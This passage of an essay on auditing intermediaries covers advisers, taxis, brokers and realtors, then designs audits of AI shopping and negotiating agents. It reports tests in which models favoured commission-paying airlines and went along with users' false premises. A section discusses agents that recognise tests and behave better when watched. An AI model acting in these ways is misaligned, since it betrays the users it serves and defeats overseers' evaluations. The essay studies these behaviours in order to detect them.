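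n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × ((z1 + z2) × sd / gap)²

with the same error rates as before. With no correlation, that is again 112 pairs, but with a correlation of 0.9 it is about 11.

### Advisers and insurance salespeople

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some posed as clients who chased returns by moving their money into whatever had risen lately, which suits advisers' financial interests. Others brought portfolios that went against those interests, such as index funds with very low fees or a large holding of one company's stock. A competent and loyal adviser would discourage chasing returns and leave the index funds alone.

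The advisers did not correct their clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

Varying the portfolios helps to separate disloyalty from poor skill. Advisers who knew too little would probably make mistakes in both directions, but these advisers leaned toward higher fees. This test can't fully separate the two, because some advisers may sincerely believe in the funds they sell. A ban on commissions would not correct that mistaken belief, though the client loses the same amount either way.

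Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, tested life insurance agents in India who earn commissions. *Bad Advice*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, places the work in Chennai in 2010 and 2011. The right answer was known because some products strictly dominate others, meaning they leave the customer better off whatever happens. For example, a customer might do better by buying plain cover for a fixed number of years and saving the rest of the money than by buying a policy that combines cover with savings.

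The salespeople overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable, dominated products that paid them high commissions. They seemed to aim for the largest premium, on which their commission depended. They also went along with uninformed customers' beliefs, even when those beliefs were wrong. Such customers probably left satisfied, so a star rating would not have revealed the problem.

A rule change gave Anagol and colleagues a better test of motive. When salespeople had to disclose their commission on one product, they recommended others that also paid high commissions but required no disclosure. Salespeople who had recommended the first product out of ignorance would have had little reason to drop it at that moment. The result also suggests that requiring disclosure for one kind of commission may only shift biased advice to other products.

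### Taxi rides in groups of three

Dishonesty is much easier to judge from an unnecessary detour than from a bad recommendation, so *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) studied taxis in Athens. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes (Balafoutas, 2013, *Don't get taken for a ride*). They travelled in groups of three from the same starting point to the same destination. One passenger named the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English.

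In the first round of rides, the three left one or two minutes apart, so that they faced the same traffic but no driver saw them together. Each carried a hidden satellite logger that recorded the route. Because Greek law fixes taxi fares, Balafoutas and colleagues could calculate the correct fare for any distance and split the passenger's loss into two parts:

loss = (correct fare for the route driven − correct fare for the shortest route) + (fare paid − correct fare for the route driven)

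The first part measures overtreatment and the second overcharging, which customers in most credence goods markets cannot tell apart.

Drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. They also overcharged about 20 percent of the English speakers, who presumably didn't know the fare rules, compared with about 5 percent of the others. They treated passengers dressed as rich or poor much the same.

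The average detour was 1.3 km, or 10 percent of the trip. At the daytime rate of €0.66 per kilometre, it cost the passenger about 86 cents on a fare of roughly €9.50. Few passengers would notice a loss that small, let alone complain.

Detours were also much more common than false bills. Balafoutas and colleagues found that drivers took 46 percent of passengers at least 5 percent out of their way, but overcharged in only 11 percent of possible cases. They suggest that drivers prefer detours because a detour can always be excused, whereas a wrong tariff is easy to prove. If so, protecting customers only against what they can prove would not stop most of the cheating.

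The taxi study separates disloyalty from poor skill better than the adviser study does. Drivers who didn't know the way should have got lost about as often with locals as with visitors, so the difference between the two groups' trips measures how far drivers exploited passengers' ignorance. But the city had some 14,000 taxis, so the passengers rarely met the same driver twice. The study therefore measured cheating across the market, and a visitor could not have used it to choose a driver.

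*Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) covers more than 430,000 trips by 24,506 New York drivers in 2013. Trips from Kennedy airport to Manhattan have a flat fare, so drivers gain nothing from a detour, while trips from LaGuardia run on the meter. A driver who is bad at finding the way will take long routes on both, but one who detours for money will do so only on the meter. Metered trips were 5.6 percent longer than necessary on average, and a subset of the drivers accounted for this. A reputation for each driver would help passengers in such a market avoid those who cheat.

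### Identical share orders at the same moment

*The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) reports the audit that most resembles a test of agents that buy and sell. American retail brokers usually pass customers' share orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill them outside the stock exchange. Some wholesalers pay brokers for these orders, a practice called payment for order flow. Many people suspect that customers bear the cost through worse prices.

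The law requires that customers get a price at least as good as the best public quote. If the best public offers are to buy at $258.80 and to sell at $258.90, a customer who wants to buy should pay no more than $258.90. A customer who pays $258.87 saves 3 cents, or 30 percent of the 10-cent spread between the two quotes. Saving 50 percent of the spread means trading at the midpoint, which in effect makes the trade free.

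The project began by accident when the professors placed identical orders through two accounts to test an algorithm and, a day later, one account was down $150 and the other up $12, according to InvestmentNews' *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* (2022). They then opened six accounts at five brokers and, over five and a half months, used their own money to place 85,000 orders worth $16 million. They chose 128 stocks that differed in price, company size, volatility and ease of trading. They typically bought about $100 of a stock through the accounts at the same time, sold it half an hour later, and randomised which broker received its order first.

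The results below come from Schwarz and colleagues. The last column gives the cost of buying and then selling, without commissions.

| Account | Saving, as % of the spread | Payment to the broker, cents per share | Cost of buying and selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2 | 0.099 | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 36.1 | 0.180 | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | 35.8 | none | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 26.8 | 0.215 | 0.31% |
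| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5 | not available | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8 | none | 0.46% |

For a customer who buys and sells $10,000 of shares, the best and worst accounts differ by about $39. Customers see the prices of their own trades but can't detect this difference, because nobody else placed the same order at the same second. Schwarz said the difference "is huge, and nobody knows it," according to WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022).

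Payment for order flow explained little of the difference in savings between brokers. TD Ameritrade's customers saved 3.4 cents per share more than Robinhood's, but the payments to the two brokers differed by only about a tenth of a cent. One of the accounts without such payments had the smallest savings.

The professors then asked the brokers where each order had gone. TD Ameritrade's advantage over Robinhood was 22.5 percent of the spread whether the two orders went to the same wholesaler or to different ones. The wholesalers were giving different prices to different brokers' customers for the same trade.

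It is less certain why wholesalers offer some brokers worse prices. Wholesalers lose money when they trade with people who know something they don't, or with many people who are all buying at once, so they may offer worse prices to brokers whose customers often trade in these ways. The professors found some support for this, as the price that wholesalers offered varied as much with the balance of buying and selling in the surrounding minute as it did between the best and worst brokers. A broker with many customers may also get better terms because wholesalers want its business more.

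An audit of this kind measures how much worse one intermediary's deals are, but it can't determine whether the cause is poor skill, disloyalty or the mix of customers the intermediary serves. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that used 150,000 trades, found large, lasting price differences between the wholesalers that a single broker used. Many brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and some consistently sent more to the more expensive wholesalers. The mix of customers can't explain that, since the same customers could have had better prices from other wholesalers. The routing looks like neglect or the pursuit of some interest other than the customer's.

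This design suits delegated deals because several intermediaries can receive the same instruction at the same moment, whether it is an order to a broker or a request to an agent. The outcome is a price, so nobody has to judge whether advice was sensible. Each account also handled thousands of orders, so the results can be used to rate individual firms, which is what a customer needs when choosing a provider.

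Shares are easier to compare than most things an agent buys. Many people can buy shares in the same company at once, but a second-hand sofa can go to only one buyer, and its seller would notice if six people sent the same opening message. Share prices also have a public midpoint, which shows how far even the best broker falls short. Without such a benchmark, identical orders can show which intermediary did best, but not whether it did well.

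### Brokers who sell their own homes

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, studied American real estate brokers without using undercover shoppers. They compared homes that brokers sold for clients with homes that brokers sold for themselves. After allowing for recorded differences between the houses, the brokers' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

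The incentives would explain this. On a $300,000 house, a price 3.7 percent higher brings in another $11,100. A broker who personally keeps 1.5 percent of the price earns about $167 by holding out for that extra money on a client's house, but the full $11,100 on their own. A broker paid this way gains by persuading clients to accept an early offer.

Comparing brokers' sales of their own houses with their sales of clients' houses separates disloyalty from poor skill, because a broker who bargains badly should do so for both. But the houses and the sellers may differ. Brokers may buy better homes to begin with, or make improvements that listings don't record. Brokers' own houses stay on the market longer, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a more attractive house at a fair price should sell faster. Brokers may also be more patient sellers. A client who has to move for a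 new job may want a quick sale, and a broker who arranges one at a slightly lower price has served that client well. However, Levitt and Syverson found larger distortions where brokers had a greater advantage in information, which a difference in patience would not obviously produce.

### What audits cost and what they miss

A taxi audit is cheap. At the regulated tariff, 348 rides of average length would cost about €3,300 in fares, and the first 174 took 63 hours. The share orders were cheaper per order. Even at the worst account's cost of 0.46 percent, buying and then selling $8 million of shares would lose about $37,000, or 43 cents per order, before commissions. A meeting with a financial adviser takes a trained auditor's time and produces one recommendation. The cost of auditing shopping agents would fall somewhere in between. The 11 matched pairs in the household example would require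 22 purchases at $500 each, or $11,000, unless the auditor could return the goods.

Most audits also involve deception. The taxi drivers collected their fares, but the insurance salespeople spent time on customers who were never going to buy. Researchers can't ask for consent at the time, because a salesperson who recognises a shopper will behave better than usual. They can limit the harm by keeping visits short and not naming individuals, but this makes the results less useful to customers. The share traders mostly avoided this problem because they were real customers risking their own money.

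Shoppers can also differ from the customers they imitate. Many people choose a financial adviser on a friend's recommendation, and an adviser who cheats them may lose the friend's business too. A shopper arrives as a stranger with a script and doesn't come back, so an audit may overstate how badly advisers treat their regular clients. Schneider tried to address this in his garage experiment by promising to return.

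An audit also works only for cases with a known right answer, and those tend to be simple. CCMR's *Empirical Research on U.S. Retail Options Markets*, a staff report from a policy group on financial regulation, makes this criticism of a similar test of stock options. That test found that higher payments to brokers went with worse prices, but its roughly 7,000 trades were all market orders, which tell the broker to trade at once at the best available price. Real customers also use limit orders, which set the worst price they will accept. Order type mattered in the share experiment too. The best account saved 47 percent of the spread with market orders, but no account saved more than about 32 percent with limit orders designed to trade immediately.

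Auditors can add harder cases, but loyal and competent advisers will disagree about them. Two good brokers might give a homeowner opposite advice about an offer that expires tonight, and the researchers could not mark either one wrong.

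## Auditing AI negotiators

In the Athens study, even passengers who left a minute apart rode with different drivers, but an auditor can put the same AI agent through the same negotiation a hundred times. The seller, the goods and the principal's instructions stay the same each time. The auditor can then switch to another model or version, or tell the agent that one seller pays a commission, and rerun the negotiation with everything else unchanged. Anthropic used this method when it ran its office market four times with different models.

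### Nine pairs instead of 112 purchases

Suppose two agents buy the same item under the same conditions, so that, as with the share orders, much of the ordinary price variation cancels out. If the difference between the two prices has a standard deviation of $30, the auditor can detect the $25 gap between a good and a poor agent, with the same error rates as before, after

n = ((z1 + z2) × 30 / 25)² = (2.487 × 30 / 25)² ≈ 9 pairs

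Without pairing, the audit needed 112 purchases by each agent. The $30 standard deviation of the difference between paired prices is an assumption, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 between the two prices. If the auditor had to estimate the standard deviation from the same purchases, the number of pairs needed would rise to about 11.

Pairing saves the most purchases when the gap is small. To detect $5 of shading, the auditor needs 223 pairs, compared with about 2,800 purchases by each agent without pairing. At $500 each, those 446 paired purchases would still cost $223,000 unless the auditor could return or resell the goods, while simulated purchases would need only computing time.

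With a simulated seller, the auditor also knows the lowest price the seller would have accepted. If that price is $450 and the agents pay $480 and $505, even the better agent overpays by $30.

### Building a full test

An audit could start with simulated sellers that follow a script. In Liu's benchmark, the opponent concedes by a fixed rule, because results would otherwise depend on which AI model played the opponent. Each agent also gets the same instructions against all seven of the opponent's tactics, so the auditor can measure the effect of each tactic.

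Liu checked the test by running simple rule-following agents through it. A careful agent reached the right outcome without breaching a duty in 92 percent of scenarios, so the test can be passed. One that accepted the first offer was disloyal in 99 percent, and one that never conceded drove the opponent away in 97 percent. Auditors need such checks because a test that rewards stubbornness or speed could rank agents in the wrong order.

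The next step is to vary what the principal tells the agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI models bargain over cars, electronics and property, using real retail prices and estimated wholesale costs. They gave buyers five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost, where the right result is no deal. Buyers with larger budgets tended to settle sooner and get smaller discounts, although they were always told to get the lowest price. A household that mentions a generous limit may therefore pay a higher price, and it could not tell this from its receipts.

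The choice of seller matters too. When the weakest model sold, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, or $13 on a $500 purchase. Detecting that difference would take about 33 pairs under the earlier assumptions. A seller that gives in easily may make agents look more alike than they are, so some of the scripted sellers should be tough.

Auditors should test deals worth from perhaps $20 to $50,000, since a provider on commission gains more by cheating on a large purchase. They should also run each case with and without a user who answers the agent's questions, since Pan and colleagues found that agents bargain better when a user answers their questions.

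Scripted sellers use only the tactics their designer thought of, so the audit then has to move to live markets. For standard goods, several agents can buy the same item at the same moment, as the professors did with shares. For one-off goods such as second-hand sofas, the auditor could list, say, twenty similar sofas, each with a secret minimum price, and would then know the best deal available to each agent that bargained.

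Finally, the auditor has to repeat the test whenever the agent changes, because results can quickly go out of date. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated an earlier test of whether models recommend a more expensive, sponsored flight. GPT-4o did so 45 percent of the time, while the original results implied about 71 percent. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

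### What auditors have tested so far

Nobody seems to have published an audit that gives paid AI agents identical real orders, as the professors did with brokers. Audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly test advice or the behavior of models in simulated shops.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) came closest to mystery shopping in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots and asked each one three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, without logging in, and in Google searches, which sometimes show an AI summary. They used household internet connections in the Netherlands. They also sent the same questions through the channels that software developers use, and collected 1,536 responses in all.

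When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, an average of only 18 percent of the products it named appeared in both answers. The figure was 29 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for Google's summaries. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the method counts "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT was also by far the most likely to state a personal preference, which it did in 79 percent of answers that recommended a product, against 7 percent for Gemini. Shoppers could therefore infer little from its confident tone about whether they would get the same advice if they asked again, and an auditor likewise learns little about the service by asking only once.

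Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not judge whether the recommended products were good. Which?, a British consumer organisation, can do that because it tests products in laboratories. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* describes how Which? staff asked the free version of ChatGPT for recommendations in 20 categories and compared them with their own results. They judged that fewer than half of the searches they analysed produced a good set. One recommendation was a child car seat that Which? had issued a safety alert about.

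In September 2025, Which? also put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity. One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for tax-free savings as £25,000, when the real limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without correcting the mistake, much as the insurance salespeople in India had gone along with their customers' wrong beliefs. Developers have since replaced the models behind these scores.

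Tests in simulated shops measure competence more precisely. In Visa's test, another AI played the shopper. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that the models succeeded about 57 percent of the time overall. The five most expensive models to run averaged 67 percent and the five cheapest 50 percent, so a higher running cost was only a rough sign of quality. The best models scored 82 percent and the third-placed one 76 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

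Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which eight models received a vague instruction. The models found the lowest unit price less often when inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. A provider that limits computing to save money could likewise cause its agents to miss lower prices, without favouring any seller.

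Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested loyalty in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by changing the provider's incentive, an experiment that *Just Ask for a Table* repeated. They told models playing a flight-booking assistant that certain airlines paid the company a commission, and suggested giving those airlines priority. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

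These rates show what a model does when its operator suggests favouring sponsors, in tests that involved no real booking service. An operator's suggestion also seems to affect models differently from an advertiser's label. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that agents in a mock marketplace tended to avoid products with a sponsored tag.

Auditors make mistakes as well. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price increase a marketing phrase can offset, reports that AI shoppers strongly favour whichever option comes first, so an auditor has to vary the order. Grading by AI can also introduce errors. When *Just Ask for a Table* rebuilt the sponsored-flight test from its written description, the AI grader at first had too little room to reply, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent instead of about 65 percent. In another part of the test,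 the grader counted mentions of the sponsors in the tested model's private reasoning as telling the user. The measured rate of concealment was therefore 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original test. A provider that disputes an audit could reasonably ask for the code and transcripts.

### Agents that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel software recognised the official emissions tests, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on the road. The provider of an AI agent could similarly give its best service to any request that looks like a test.

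Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. They require the auditor's questions to look like ordinary traffic, and they ask each question only once, because a provider that spotted an unusual or repeated question could send it to the genuine model and answer everyone else with a cheaper one.

A test can also fail when the provider isn't trying to cheat. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. If a model bargains more carefully when it suspects a test, the audit will overstate how carefully it bargains in real deals.

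Shading can be much harder to find if the agent recognises the auditor's cases. Suppose an agent normally shades by $5 but recognises half of the cases and doesn't shade in those. The average gap falls to $2.50, and the auditor needs about 890 pairs instead of 223. If the agent recognises every case, no number of pairs will reveal the shading.

Simulated negotiations are the easiest to repeat but probably also the easiest for an agent to recognise as tests. Auditors can therefore run similar cases in simulation and with real sellers. Suppose an agent overpays by $2 in simulations and by $12 on live purchases of the same kind. Real sellers may be tougher than the scripted ones, but then other agents should also overpay by more on live purchases. If only this agent does, it becomes more likely that it recognised the tests.

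Auditing through the developer channel has a similar weakness. The channel suits auditors because they can choose the model and its settings, but customers don't use it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question through ChatGPT's website and its developer channel within a fraction of a second of each other. On average, the two answers shared only 12 percent of the websites they cited. An audit of the developer channel could therefore be accurate for that channel but fail to describe the service households receive.

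### Who pays and who publishes

An auditor who depends on the company may report what the company wants. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

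Several auditors of AI shopping have interests of their own. Visa wants people to pay through agents. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a study in which 86 percent of 220 shopping questions produced a repeatable factual conflict. The study was by Product.ai, a startup whose business is checking product claims. Which? sells subscriptions to its own reviews, which compete with a chatbot's advice. Anthropic tested its own models in Project Deal. None of these interests proves that a result is wrong, and Anthropic's result was unfavorable to its smaller model, but these auditors were not assigned at random or paid from a common fund.

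Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that on August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers access to data. The company pays for the audit, as the plants in Gujarat did, though the law sets rules for the auditor's independence. These audits check whether the company meets its legal obligations, such as assessing risks to consumers, and not whether users get good deals.

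The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, helps banks and insurers test their AI systems before and during use. NatWest, Monzo and Santander are in the first group. This testing can help an honest firm find faults, but because firms volunteer and know they are being tested, it can't show how a firm behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

Publishing results can change what customers do. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores then rose and customers' spending began to respond to hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent, but Daniel Ho and colleagues showed in 2019 that this finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the region before the grades appeared, and illness fell just as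 much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

A published grade can therefore attract customers and improve scores without clear evidence that the food became safer. Agents' grades could have the same problem if providers trained their agents on the audited cases, so auditors would have to keep writing new ones. The restaurant grade cards still had an advantage over the public records of financial advisers' misconduct, which many clients don't know about, because diners saw the grade at the door when deciding whether to go in. For the same reason, an agent's score would probably work best on the sign-up page.

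### How many audits a year

In the earlier example, the household noticed $5 of shading 3 percent of the time, but the chance of detection had to be about 5 percent to keep the provider honest. Audits can make up the difference by adding about 2.1 percentage points per deal, or 0.42 over the household's 20 purchases a year.

Suppose each audit catches a shading provider 80 percent of the time, and one customer in ten sees the published result and leaves. Each audit then adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the provider's risk, so the provider faces enough risk at 0.42 / 0.08 audits a year, or a little over five.

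False alarms raise the number, because an audit that wrongly accuses an honest provider also drives away customers and makes honesty less rewarding. With 223 pairs, 5 percent of audits of honest providers would end in a false accusation. Reducing that to 1 percent takes 362 pairs.

| Customers who leave after a bad result | Audits a year needed with 5% false alarms | Audits a year needed with 1% false alarms |
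|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Half | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| A quarter | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| A tenth | 8.6 | 5.7 |

Six of the more careful audits a year are therefore enough even if only a tenth of customers react. If the auditor made real $500 purchases and resold the goods for a fifth less, the six audits would cost about $430,000, or 43 cents a year for each of the provider's million households. Shading costs each household $100. The calculation assumes the auditor pairs the provider's agent with one that doesn't shade, and the audits cover the purchases on which the provider is tempted to cheat. For example, a provider that shaded only on repairs could pass every audit of fridges and flights.

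The timing of audits matters as well as their number. Iván Marinovic, Andrzej Skrzypacz and Felipe Varas (2018) modelled firms that can pay to have their quality certified. In their model, the same market can settle into frequent or rare certification, and firms can certify so often that the cost uses up most of what their reputation earns. This is a reason not to let providers set the audit schedule, since they might all buy monthly certificates because their rivals do.

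In a 2020 paper, the same three economists asked when an outside inspector should visit a firm that values its reputation. If the inspector only wants to keep the firm working hard, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, because a firm that knew the next visit was a year away could relax until then. If the inspector also wants up-to-date information about quality, visits on fixed dates can be better.

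Both reasons apply to AI agents. Customers need to know how a new version performs, so an audit soon after each update is useful, even though the provider will expect it. But that audit does little to prevent shading that starts a week later. To prevent that, the six audits in the calculation would have to come at random times, from accounts that the provider can't tell apart from its customers'.
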